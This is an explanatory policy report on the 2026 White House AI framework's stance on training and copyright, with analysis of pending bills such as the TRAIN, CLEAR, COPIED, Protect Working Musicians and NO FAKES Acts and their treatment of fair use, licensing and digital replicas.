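The administration agreed with AI developers that training on copyrighted material is lawful but asked Congress not to write that view into law, so developers could still lose in court and owe damages. Its recommendations that Congress preempt state AI laws may matter more to them in practice. According to TheWrap, AI companies complain that differing state laws make it difficult to operate.

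Some free-market groups approved of the framework's position on training as a matter of principle. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* argued that "fair use is fair use" whether the user is a person or a computer. But it criticized the framework's child-safety proposals, including the suggestion that platforms rely on parents to confirm a user's age.

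The group is right that fair use has no separate test for machines, but that doesn't settle whether training is fair use. A person who copied millions of books onto a hard drive to sell a product would also need a defense, and a court would consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

The legal scholar who runs the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World defended the framework in more detail. The site's *Trump's Copyright Deal* (2026) describes many of the White House's positions as similar to ones the scholar had already published, including the argument that training serves a highly transformative purpose and the case for a federal replica law. The scholar wanted that law to be narrow, to leave room for innovation and free speech, and thought that state laws on voice clones risked "potentially inconsistent and overbroad approaches".

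The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has defended fair use for training for reasons that have little to do with helping AI companies. Its lawyers wrote about the lawsuits, not the framework. In *EFF to Courts*, Noble and McSherry (2026) argued that copyright exists to encourage new markets and new creators. They said that using it to "lock in existing gatekeepers" and protect large rights holders' profits would help neither the public nor individual artists. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026) warned against seeing the lawsuits simply as a fight between small authors and large technology companies.

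EFF's concern about gatekeepers fits some industries better than others. Record companies often own the recordings that a music model needs, so they could receive most of the money from a licensing requirement, while singers would get only what their contracts allow. In books, however, Meta found that individual authors usually held the rights to license training, so payments might reach them. Licensing costs could also favor the richest AI companies over new ones. This is a serious objection to a general duty to license, but it applies to almost any expense a new company faces, including computing power.

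Before the framework appeared, nearly 1,000 artists signed an advertisement in *The New York Times* that called generative AI "theft — plain and simple". The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' groups and industry bodies including the record companies' association, organized the advertisement and urged developers to negotiate licenses. In response, Tech Policy Press' *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* accepted that artists have legitimate worries about their livelihoods but accused the campaign of "sleight of hand and reductionist rhetoric". "Theft" does assume the answer to the legal question, since copying that is fair use is not infringement. The word fits pirated downloads better than training on purchased books, as Judge Alsup's ruling illustrates.

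Alan Butler, the executive director of the privacy group EPIC, objected to the framework's general priorities. He called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" in EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) and urged Congress to do better.

### Did the White House prejudge the training question?

The White House stated its view on the legal question and then asked the courts to decide it. An author could object that the government should not do both, but its view does not bind any judge, and it acknowledged opposing arguments in the same sentence. The Recording Academy even thought this acknowledgment helped creators, because it confirmed that the question is still open.

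Others repeated the administration's belief in stronger terms. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance wrote that the framework "holds" that training does not violate copyright law, which is closer to how lawyers describe a ruling. The law firm Baker Botts wrote in *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that, in the administration's view, training "falls squarely within the fair use exception", although it also explained that the courts would decide. The White House's own wording was less definite. The belief should carry little weight with a judge, but a developer could still use it in negotiations to persuade a publisher that a lawsuit would fail.

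The objection is a fair criticism of the administration's neutrality, but it does not show that creators have lost their chance in court. It became more serious when the Justice Department later took a side in the OpenAI litigation.

### Can individual creators afford to wait for the courts?

Leaving courts to decide whether AI training is lawful mainly helps people who can afford to sue. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, counted more than 100 copyright cases against AI companies by June 2026, most of which involve fair use. Yet courts had issued only a few judgments when the framework appeared, more than three years after the first of these suits. An illustrator or session musician probably cannot afford a case that lasts so long. Many also fail to register their works in time, and under the Copyright Act late registration generally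 rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees. Without those, a successful claim over a single illustration may be worth less than the cost of bringing it.

The best answer to concerns about relying on the courts is that class actions can help creators who don't bring their own suits. Three writers brought *Bartz*, but the settlement covered a much larger group, and the Authors Guild helped writers file their claims. Congress is not necessarily faster than the courts, and the NO FAKES Act was still waiting for a vote when the framework appeared. Complete Music Update suggested that legal uncertainty gives AI companies more reason to buy licenses while the cases continue.

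These replies help some creators more than others. Anthropic settled after Alsup ruled against it over its pirated library, so the payment does not show that an author can win money for training on lawfully bought copies. Companies that want to reduce their legal risk will also tend to approach a record label with a large catalog before a songwriter with ten songs.

Class actions do not help creators who do not own the copyright in their work. Screenwriters usually transfer the copyright to the studio that hires them. According to *Know Your Rights*, a page from the Writers Guild of America West, the Guild wrote to the heads of seven entertainment companies in December 2024 urging them to stop AI companies' "theft of writers' work". The Guild had to appeal to the studios because they owned the scripts and the writers could not sue over them. Deferring to the courts leaves these writers dependent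 on whether their employers choose to litigate.

### Is licensing worth much without a duty to license?

The White House wanted Congress to make collective negotiation easier without addressing when a license is required. Newstex doubted this would be useful and suggested that a licensing system could be pointless if companies faced no penalty for ignoring it.

In reply, ChatGPT Is Eating the World argued that fair use and licensing are "not mutually exclusive". Google won fair use cases over image search and Google Books, but it later agreed to pay news publishers to feature their articles in Google News Showcase. Companies may pay for convenience, good relations or material they could not otherwise get, even when the law lets them copy for free.

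The Showcase example shows that a fair use ruling would not end licensing, but it also suggests that creators with little bargaining power would get little from the licensing that remained. Google launched Showcase in 2020 partly because authorities in France and Australia were pressing it to pay publishers, and it chose which publishers to approach and what to offer them. An AI company in the same position could license a few major newspapers and ignore freelance writers.

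The antitrust exemption is still worth having, but its timing matters because developers have some reason to deal with groups of small rights holders while the law is unsettled. They will have much less reason if the courts rule in developers' favor before Congress acts.

### Would performers lose state protection?

Entertainment groups had defended state AI laws before the framework was released, and some of the groups that praised the framework had a stake in those laws. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ban on such laws, RIAA (2025), the record companies' association, said that federal and state governments both had "a critical role to play in protecting creators". In December, IATSE, the union for film and stage crews, agreed that the country needed a national framework that respects copyright. But it called Trump's order against state AI laws "an invitation for lawlessness",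 because the order would stop states from protecting workers before Congress had passed anything.

IATSE's objection applies less directly to the framework, which would have Congress itself override the state laws, but that could still leave a gap in protection.

The Recording Academy was more optimistic. It thought the promise that states would keep their traditional police powers "potentially preserves the viability" of replica laws in Tennessee, Illinois and California. The hedge is warranted because California's rules on replicas of dead performers would be much harder to defend as generally applicable than Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

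Supporters of preemption can answer that a single federal right would help more people than the state laws do. An actor in a state with no publicity law would gain a claim, and a singer would no longer have to work out which state's rules apply to a song posted online. That is a strong argument for a federal replica law, but it supports overriding state laws only if the federal law passes at the same time and protects performers at least as well. In their statements approving the framework, SAG-AFTRA, the studios and the Copyright Alliance did not make their support conditional on this.

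### What SAG-AFTRA sought from the studios

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was seeking AI protections through collective bargaining as well as through Congress. On the day the union welcomed the framework, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told an AFL-CIO summit in Washington that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). AI was again a central issue in the union's negotiations with the Hollywood studios, which were then under way to replace the 2023 contract due to expire in June.

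The union's best-known demand was the "Tilly tax", named after the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) describes it as a charge on the use of AI characters in films. The 2023 agreement already required studios to bargain before casting a synthetic performer in an actor's place, but it set no price. A fixed charge would reduce what a studio saves by replacing an actor, and the union would not have to negotiate over each character separately.

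This would address a problem that replica laws don't cover. An actor can lose work to a character like Tilly Norwood while keeping control of their own face. A union can bargain over that lost work without having to prove that anyone copied anything.

SAG-AFTRA and the studios reached a new agreement in May 2026. Like the 2023 contract, it does not bind outside AI developers or strangers who clone an actor's voice. Performers' protection against them still depends on copyright owners, state law and any legislation Congress passes, so the union kept lobbying for the NO FAKES Act while it bargained.

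## Bills on AI training and collective licensing

Members of both parties had already proposed several bills on AI training when the White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to affect the courts' fair use decisions. Some would help copyright owners find out which works a developer had used. Others would make training without consent unlawful, even if the courts ruled that it was fair use. In May 2026, a House member introduced a bill that would let small owners of music copyrights bargain jointly with AI companies.

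### How the TRAIN Act would work

A songwriter who suspects that a company trained a model on her songs needs evidence before she can sue, and most of it is in the company's records. Current law does not require developers to disclose anything to creators, according to *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), a summary from the office of Senator Peter Welch, the bill's lead Senate sponsor. The TRAIN Act would let her obtain the records before deciding whether to sue.

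The House version, the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would add the procedure to the Copyright Act as section 514. The songwriter would file a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal trial court. She would swear that she believes in good faith that the developer trained on her work, wants the records to find out, and will use them only to protect her rights. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge reviewing it first. The developer would then have to promptly hand over copies of the works it used, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" those works.

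She could ask only about works that she probably owns or controls. These include works of which she is a "beneficial owner", which courts generally take to mean an author who sold the copyright in return for royalties. Some musicians could therefore use the procedure even though a publisher or label holds their rights, but a screenwriter whose script belonged to a studio from the start probably could not.

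If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work, and the developer could try to prove otherwise. The presumption covers copying, not infringement, so the developer could still argue fair use. A court could also penalize an owner who requested a subpoena in bad faith.

The TRAIN Act is modeled on an existing procedure that lets copyright owners subpoena an internet company for the identity of a suspected pirate. Under that procedure, the owner must already have found the infringing material and identify it in a notice, while the TRAIN Act would require only an honest suspicion. Chen wrote on a Berkeley law journal's blog that the bill would give owners unprecedented access to training data.

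The low threshold is necessary, because an owner who could already prove the copying would hardly need the subpoena. But the threshold would also be expensive for developers. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that they have resisted disclosure because of the cost of identifying tens of millions of works in their datasets and because they fear attracting lawsuits. The bill sets no fee and no limit on the number of requests, so a developer might have to search its data thousands of times.

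The confidentiality rule could also hinder copyright owners. It bars anyone who receives records from showing them to others "without proper authorization or consent", but the bill does not specify whose consent counts. Read strictly, the rule could stop two novelists from comparing the records they received before hiring a lawyer together.

Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis proposed public disclosure instead. Their CLEAR Act, the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require a developer to send the Copyright Office a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each registered work in a training dataset at least 30 days before releasing the model or using it commercially. The Office would publish these notices in an online database. Developers would also have to file notices for models already in use.

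An illustrator could search that database without filing anything in court, but only if she had registered her work. A company would pay the Copyright Office at least $5,000 for a missing notice, with total penalties capped at $2.5 million a year. A large developer might prefer to pay that amount. It should worry more that a court could order it to stop using a work until it files the notice, because it cannot easily remove one work from a finished model.

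### Would disclosure affect a fair use ruling?

An opponent of the TRAIN Act could reasonably argue that disclosure would "impact" the courts' fair use decisions, contrary to the framework's request. Fair use depends on evidence, and authors lost *Kadrey v. Meta* largely because they had so little evidence of market harm. If novelists learned exactly which books a company had used, an economist could compare sales of those books with sales of similar books it had not used. Copies of the training files might also show that the books came from a pirate site, which mattered a great deal to Judge Alsup in *Bartz*. Developers who knew whose works they had used would also find licensing easier, which could strengthen an owner's claim to lost license fees.

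Welch, one of the bill's supporters, said that owners should be able to find out whether their work was used and "should get compensated if it was", according to Publishers Weekly's *Senate Bill Tries Again to Make AI Training Transparent* (2025).

The opposing argument is better, because the TRAIN Act would not change the fair use test. Parties to a lawsuit can already demand each other's records, so the bill mainly gives owners earlier access to evidence that a court could order a developer to produce. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the companies were known to have copied the authors' books and still won on training. Disclosure would therefore affect how many owners sue more than how judges rule. The White House wants courts to resolve the fair use question, so it has little reason to object to judges having more evidence.

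The sponsors evidently did not see the framework as an obstacle. A month after its release, Senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn met more than 20 musicians on Capitol Hill to promote the TRAIN Act and the NO FAKES Act (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch and Blackburn Host 20+ Music Artists on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

### Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn's discussion draft of 18 March 2026, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (U.S. Senate), includes the TRAIN Act as one of its seventeen titles. Another title would amend section 107 so that unauthorized copying or "computational processing" of copyrighted works to train or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use".

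This conflicts directly with the framework because it would leave the courts no fair use question to decide about training. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflects the White House's priorities but "seems to run counter" to its deference to the courts. The Recording Academy also saw a conflict. Senator Marsha Blackburn nevertheless presented the draft as a way to carry out the president's plan. She wrote in her office's 22 April press release, *What They Are Saying* (2026), that it would address the framework's "six key objectives", including protecting creators.

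A fixed rule would help authors, since a freelance writer could demand payment without first funding a test case. But the draft would reach well beyond the companies that authors are suing. Its definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That includes spam filters, which engineers train on emails that are mostly copyrighted. The provision has no exception for research, although the Copyright Office considered noncommercial research among the uses most likely to be fair. A university that trained a model on old newspapers to study changes in language would lose the fair use defense, as OpenAI would.

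The draft also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. A court would presume that the new model contains the copyrighted material used to train the older one. To rebut that presumption, the developer would need clear and convincing evidence that it used only authorized material or that the new model contains no copyrighted expression and cannot reproduce any. Few developers could prove this if someone else trained the older model.

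Any AI output that "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works would also count as infringement. Infringement normally requires an output to be substantially similar to the original. The draft does not define "derives from." If the phrase meant only that a model had learned from a work, almost everything a language model writes could infringe. A court might read it more narrowly, to cover adaptations such as sequels and translations.

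In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, listed the fair use provision among several that it thought would do lasting damage to American technological leadership. Whether the provision would do so depends on how much licenses would cost developers, which nobody knows. The broad definitions are a more certain problem. Blackburn could fix them by limiting the rule to commercial generative models, but the narrower rule would still contradict the framework.

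### Two bills that go around fair use

On 21 July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2367, the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would let people sue anyone who trains a commercial generative AI system on their personal data or copyrighted work without their express prior consent. Five days earlier, the novelist David Baldacci had told a Senate subcommittee that finding out an AI system could imitate his storylines felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had created (Giella, 2026).

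The bill does not mention fair use. It would create a legal claim separate from copyright infringement, so the fair use defense would not apply. A court could rule that a company's training was fair use and still hold the company liable for the same training under the new law. The National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) concluded that the bill would make the defense effectively meaningless for AI companies.

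A successful claimant could recover her actual losses, three times the company's profits from the use, or $1,000, whichever is greatest, and could also receive punitive damages. She would not need to have registered her work. The company could not rely on consent in its terms of service if the training went beyond what was reasonably necessary to provide the service.

The claim would belong to the individual whose data or work the company used, and the bill covers any copyrighted material "generated by an individual". A screenwriter might therefore be able to sue over a script that a studio owns. If so, the bill would help writers who have no copyright claim of their own, but developers might need permission from both the writer and the studio.

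S. 2367 is hard to reconcile with the framework. The White House wanted courts to decide whether companies may train on copyrighted works, but under this bill a company that won on fair use would still need permission. The most literal reading of the framework would allow the bill, because courts would go on deciding fair use as before, but that reading is implausible.

The *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (COPIED Act, S. 1396) would require consent for AI training only for works that have been labeled (U.S. Senate, 2025). Owners could label a file with machine-readable information about its origin and history. Nobody could then knowingly train an AI system on that file for a commercial purpose without getting the owner's informed consent and following the owner's terms, including any on payment. The same rules would apply if the label had been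 unlawfully removed and the developer knew, or should have known, about the unlawful removal.

A photographer could protect new pictures by labeling them when she published them. The bill would do much less for a novel that a developer had scanned from paper, since the scan would carry no label. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Senators propose COPIED Act* (2024) observed that an earlier version had no exceptions and did not mention fair use. The 2025 text preserves copyright owners' rights under other laws, but not the defenses of people who use their works. For labeled works, it therefore conflicts with the framework in the same way as S. 2367.

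### Why setting a price together is risky

The framework's other proposal on training was to let rights holders negotiate together without antitrust liability. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement among competitors on price as illegal without asking whether the price was reasonable. Romance novelists compete with one another, so if a thousand of them agreed that none would license a book for training at less than $1,000, an AI company could sue them for three times its losses, and the Justice Department could prosecute. A joint refusal to deal with the company until it raised its offer would be risky for the same reason.

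Antitrust law makes no general exception for small sellers who bargain together with a large buyer. Employees may bargain collectively through a union, but most authors and songwriters are self-employed.

Music licensing societies show that joint licensing can be lawful. A radio station cannot negotiate with every songwriter whose work it plays. Songwriters and publishers therefore authorize a society such as ASCAP or BMI to license public performances of their songs. The society sells the station a blanket license to its whole catalog for one fee, tracks what stations play, and divides the money among its members. In 1979 the Supreme Court held in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* that blanket licensing was not automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because a license to millions of songs is a product that no songwriter could offer alone.

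The two societies also operate under court-supervised settlements with the Justice Department that date from 1941. They must license anyone who applies, and a federal judge can set the fee if a society and an applicant cannot agree. Members can still make their own deals. These terms, which took decades of litigation to work out, limit what the societies can charge.

A new society for AI training could copy this model without a new law, but it would face legal risk until a court approved the arrangement. An antitrust exemption would remove most of that risk. It could also let the society do things that the music societies are not allowed to do, such as withholding its whole catalog until a developer pays more.

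Scholars disagree on whether such societies would work for training data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a report updated on 17 November. One scholar argued that the societies, along with services that already gather many works in one place, could make a market feasible. Another doubted their practicality and noted that some large rights holders already make their own deals with AI companies. Music societies can count how often a station plays a song, but there is no agreed way to measure how much one song contributed to a model.

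### A bill for independent musicians

The closest match to the framework's licensing proposal is the Protect Working Musicians Act, which Representative Deborah Ross reintroduced in May 2026. Ross had proposed earlier versions before the White House wrote the framework, so the bill does not derive from it. The first 2026 bill, the *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covered only owners of sound recordings. Three weeks later, Ross introduced a second bill under the same title (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that also covers owners of songs.

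The bill would protect musicians, songwriters and small music companies from antitrust liability when they negotiate as a group with a large streaming service or generative AI company, or jointly refuse to license their music to one. To qualify, each must have earned less than $1 million from licensing the previous year or count as a small business under federal standards. The exemption would also override state antitrust laws. The bill does not specify when an AI company needs a license, so it meets the condition the White House attached to its proposal.

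Its findings explain why small owners want to act together. If one musician refuses a streaming service's terms, the service can do without her because listeners will hardly notice. A company training a model on millions of tracks can do without her even more easily. The Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross' *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians and Ensure Fair Negotiations* (2026) lists SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild among the supporters, although the bill would not let the Guild's novelists bargain together.

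A drafting problem could defeat much of the bill's purpose. The exemption is meant to cover negotiations with AI companies, but one condition is that only music owners and "dominant" online music platforms take part. Many AI companies are not music platforms, so under a literal reading, musicians would lose the exemption by negotiating with them. The same condition could exclude a licensing society acting for the musicians. A court might follow the obvious intent rather than the wording, but musicians who face triple damages would not want to rely on that. Congress could fix the clause with a one-line amendment.

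### What a license is worth while the law is unsettled

A simple example shows how these proposals affect the price of a license. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose a developer has trained on a novel without permission. If it loses in court it expects to owe $3,000, roughly the per-book payment in the *Bartz* settlement, and it puts its chance of losing at 30%. Its expected loss is

0.30 × $3,000 = $900.

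It therefore has reason to pay up to about $900 for a license that ends the dispute. It would be willing to pay somewhat more to avoid legal costs or to get cleaner files with the license.

If an appeals court rules for authors in a similar case and the developer raises its estimated chance of losing from 30% to 70%, the price rises to $2,100. If the appeals court rules for the AI company and the estimate falls to 5%, the price drops to $150. Blackburn's draft would push the chance of losing close to 100% and the price toward $3,000, without any court having weighed the four fair use factors.

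The $900 also depends on the novelist suing. If there is only a one in ten chance that she will, the developer's expected loss is $90. The TRAIN Act would make a lawsuit more likely by letting her find out that the company used her book. That would raise the price of a license even if the developer's chance of losing in court stayed at 30%.

Joint bargaining mainly affects how the two sides divide the gain from avoiding a trial. Suppose 10,000 novelists with one book each could sue together, at a cost to each side of $1 million, or $100 per book. If expected damages were $900 per book, the developer would pay up to $1,000 per book to settle, since it would also avoid the $100 in costs. The novelists would expect to net $800 per book from a lawsuit, so they should refuse anything less. The price would fall between $800 and $1,000. A novelist acting alone, however, would have to spend far more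 than $900 to pursue a $900 claim. The developer knows that she probably won't sue, and she might accept $50.

Authors can already share legal costs in a class action, as they did in *Bartz*, without an antitrust exemption. The exemption would also let them agree on a price before anyone sues and jointly withhold future books. That power is most valuable for works a developer cannot easily get elsewhere, such as unpublished recordings.

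It also carries the usual danger of a cartel. If the 10,000 novelists controlled most of the recent romance novels that a developer wanted, they could charge more than competing authors would, and a small AI company might be unable to pay. Ross's income limit reduces that danger by excluding the major labels, which can already negotiate well on their own. The framework has no such limit, and an exemption for all "rights holders" would let the three largest record companies set a common price, which would be much harder to justify.

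### Where the bills stood in late 2026

| Proposal | Introduced or released | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act (S. 2455, H.R. 7209) | July 2025 in the Senate, January 2026 in the House | Referred to committee in both chambers |
| CLEAR Act (S. 3813) | February 2026 | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | July 2025 | Senate Judiciary Committee |
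| COPIED Act (S. 1396) | April 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | March 2026 | Released as a discussion draft |
| Protect Working Musicians Act (H.R. 9253) | June 2026 | House Judiciary Committee |

In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, a review for the Copyright Alliance, Kim (2026) reported "significant movements" on copyright legislation that month, before the midterm elections. The House version of the TRAIN Act had gained its third cosponsor in July, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, giving it the backing of two Democrats and two Republicans. But in its November report, the Congressional Research Service still described the TRAIN, CLEAR and COPIED Acts and S. 2367 as proposals, and Blackburn's text as a discussion draft.

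The Service, which advises Congress without recommending policy, described two broad options. Congress could legislate on when training is fair use, or it could "take a wait-and-see approach" while courts decide more cases. The report cited the framework in support of waiting. If courts ruled that developers need licenses, Congress would have to consider whether companies could realistically find and pay so many owners. Besides collective licensing, the Service listed compulsory licenses and systems that would let owners opt out of training, and noted that the Copyright Office had reservations about both of these alternatives.

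Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them, with more court rulings to respond to.

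## The NO FAKES Act of 2026

On 20 May 2026, two months after the White House suggested a federal law on digital replicas, senators from both parties introduced a new version of the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act as S. 4591. It was the bill closest to the White House proposal. Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 8915, the same week, according to *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Salazar's office. The bill had now appeared four times in roughly three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

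In June, the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the May text with a revised version, which went to the full Senate. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains the revised text.

### Who holds the right and what counts as a replica

The bill would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorize digital replicas of their own voice or visual likeness. It defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. The replica must appear in a recording, image, video or transmission in which the real person either did not perform, or gave a performance whose fundamental character has been materially changed.

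A new song in a singer's cloned voice clearly meets this definition, but a cartoon of her or a recording by a human impressionist does not. The definition also excludes remixes and remasters that the copyright holder authorizes, so a record company that owns her old tracks could remix them without asking her, unless her contract forbids it.

The bill does not regulate AI training, so the singer could not use it to stop a company from training a model on her recordings.

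A synthetic performer such as Tilly Norwood is not a replica either, unless people can readily identify it as a particular real person. Under a clause the committee added for accidental resemblance, a studio would not be liable if the likeness is "purely coincidental" and the real person either has no public recognition or has a voice or face without commercial value. An unknown actor might argue that the resemblance is not coincidental if the model behind the character was trained on footage of the actor. The bill does not settle that dispute, which could become common.

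### Licenses and protection after death

A living person could license the right but not sell it, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. A license could last at most ten years and would have to be in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Under the May text, an adult's authorized representative could sign. The committee's version requires the adult's own signature, which makes it harder for a manager to license a client's voice without the client's consent. A minor's license could last at most five years, would end when the minor turned 18, and would need court approval.

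These rules do not apply to licenses under a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas, so SAG-AFTRA's contract with the studios would govern its members' work instead. After a license expired, a studio could keep using a replica it had already put into a film as long as it followed the license's terms, so the ten-year limit restricts only new uses.

When a person dies, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing recent authorized public use and filing a notice with the Copyright Office. This resembles what the Copyright Office had suggested, but the committee made renewal much easier by counting the "commercial availability" of an old recording or film as use. The estate of almost any singer whose albums are still on sale could renew for the full 70 years without doing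 anything new.

The right would also cover people who died before the bill became law. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his estate could hold the right until 2038 if it registered within 90 days of the law's effective date and showed public use in the two years before enactment. The estate would then have a legal claim over videos like those users made with Sora 2 in 2025, when it had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation. Scholars and satirists could still depict King under the bill's exceptions.

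### Liability for uploaders, toolmakers and platforms

Anyone who makes an unauthorized replica available to the public would be liable if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that it is an unauthorized replica, even if they earn no money from it. Someone who clones a voice at home and keeps the result private would not violate the bill, and neither would a studio that only stores a scan. Donaldson (2026), summarizing the bill for the law firm Holland & Knight, described liability more broadly than the text does, writing that it would apply to people who "produce or distribute" an unauthorized replica.

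Companies that supply cloning tools would be liable for a product if they design it primarily to replicate specific people without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if they market it for that purpose. A service that offers a model of one singer's voice would be at risk. The bill expressly protects the makers of general tools from liability for their users' replicas, so a general music generator would not be at risk even if some users clone the singer's voice with it.

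Platforms built around user uploads would become liable only after receiving a valid notice or a court order, or after deliberately avoiding receipt of one. The bill would place the replica right within the intellectual property exception to Section 230, the federal law that usually shields websites from liability for what users post. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage companies could use the same notice system by registering an agent with the Copyright Office. Internet access providers, and qualifying nonprofit libraries and archives, would be exempt.

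### A disputed song on a video platform

Suppose that a user posts a song in the singer's cloned voice to a video platform, and she wants it taken down.

She first sends a signed notice to the platform's registered agent. The notice must identify her, the song and its location, and state her good-faith belief that the song is an unauthorized replica and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. Her record company could send the notice instead if it has an exclusive contract with her.

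The platform then has to remove the song "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". Unlike the Take It Down Act, the bill sets no deadline in hours. The platform must also notify both the singer and the uploader. It must remove later uploads that match the song's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file or piece of material. A platform that does all this isn't liable to the singer.

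The uploader believes the song is a parody and sends a counter-notice. He must sign it by hand in front of a notary, explain briefly which exception applies, give his name and address, and agree that a federal court can hear the case. He makes his statement under penalty of perjury. Copyright law has a similar procedure for disputed takedowns, but it accepts an electronic signature and does not require a notary.

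If the platform decides to restore the song, it sends the singer a copy of the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days. It can then put the song back unless she sues, in which case it must keep the song down or remove it again. The platform can also refuse to restore the song, and the bill gives the uploader no claim against it for refusing.

The bill exempts replicas used in "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarly work, satire or parody, as long as the use is in keeping with "the public interest". If a singer sues over a song that replicates her voice, a court decides whether the song is a parody. A song that mocks her public image has a good claim to the exception. So does one that uses her voice to ridicule a politician, because the exception also covers satire. An uploader cannot turn an ordinary love song into a parody by calling it one, and labeling the song as AI-made is not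 a defense.

If the singer wins, the uploader owes her at least $5,000 plus her reasonable attorney's fees, which could be much larger. If the uploader wins, he recovers his fees only if the court finds that she did not sue in good faith. He may also have a claim for at least $25,000 if she never seriously considered whether the song was a parody before sending her notice. An uploader who dishonestly claims parody in a counter-notice could likewise owe at least $25,000, five times the minimum for the song itself.

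### What the $750,000 figure means

Before the committee vote, Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor all AI-generated likeness content. The $750,000 figure is accurate for some platforms, but the monitoring claim is wrong.

The U.S. Senate text sets fixed damages of $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 for a company that is not an online platform. A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the notice rules but still violated the act would also owe $25,000. The $750,000 figure applies to a platform that did not make that effort. It would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission of the replica, up to $750,000 per work. Since

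$750,000 ÷ $5,000 = 150,

a video could reach the limit after 150 views if a court counted each view as a separate transmission.

A claimant who proves losses above this figure could recover those losses instead, plus the defendant's profits from the replica, and a court could add punitive damages for deliberate violations. A platform that ignored the rules on cloning tools would owe a flat $750,000 per product, regardless of the number of copies.

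The bill expressly imposes no general duty to monitor for replicas. The one exception is the fingerprint rule, which requires a platform to find and remove new uploads that match material in a valid notice. Platforms would need software to check uploads, which may be a real cost for a small site. But they would be looking for particular files they already know about, and would not have to judge whether each new video contains someone's likeness.

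### Existing and future state laws

The bill would preempt state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films, but it would keep claims that existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, including its rule on cloning tools. California's law on replicas of dead people would also survive, because it took effect one day before the cutoff. The judge-made law that Bette Midler relied on would survive too, but if a court later extended it to cloned songs, a defendant might argue that the court had created a new claim.

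Under the Act, New York's expanded protection for dead performers, which took effect in December 2025, would probably no longer apply to films and recordings. It is less clear whether the narrower law it replaced would take effect again.

Under the bill, states could still pass new laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, and probably on advertisements, which its preemption clause does not mention. The sponsors' summary, in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, from Senator Blackburn's office, describes the bill more broadly as "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas". The bill's approach is a compromise between the federal minimum that the Copyright Office recommended and a single national rule. States with strong laws would keep them, but a state that waited until 2026 could not copy Tennessee's rule on cloned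 songs.

### How the bill compares with the framework

| Feature | The framework's proposal | S. 4591 | Compared with the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | Voice, likeness and "other identifiable attributes" | Voice and visual likeness | Narrower |
| Technology | AI-generated replicas | Any computer-generated replica that is highly realistic | Broader in method, but with an express realism test |
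| Conduct | Unauthorized distribution or commercial use | Making a replica available to the public, for profit or not | Narrower, because private commercial use is not covered |
| Cloning tools | Not mentioned | Tools made or marketed to imitate specific people | Broader |
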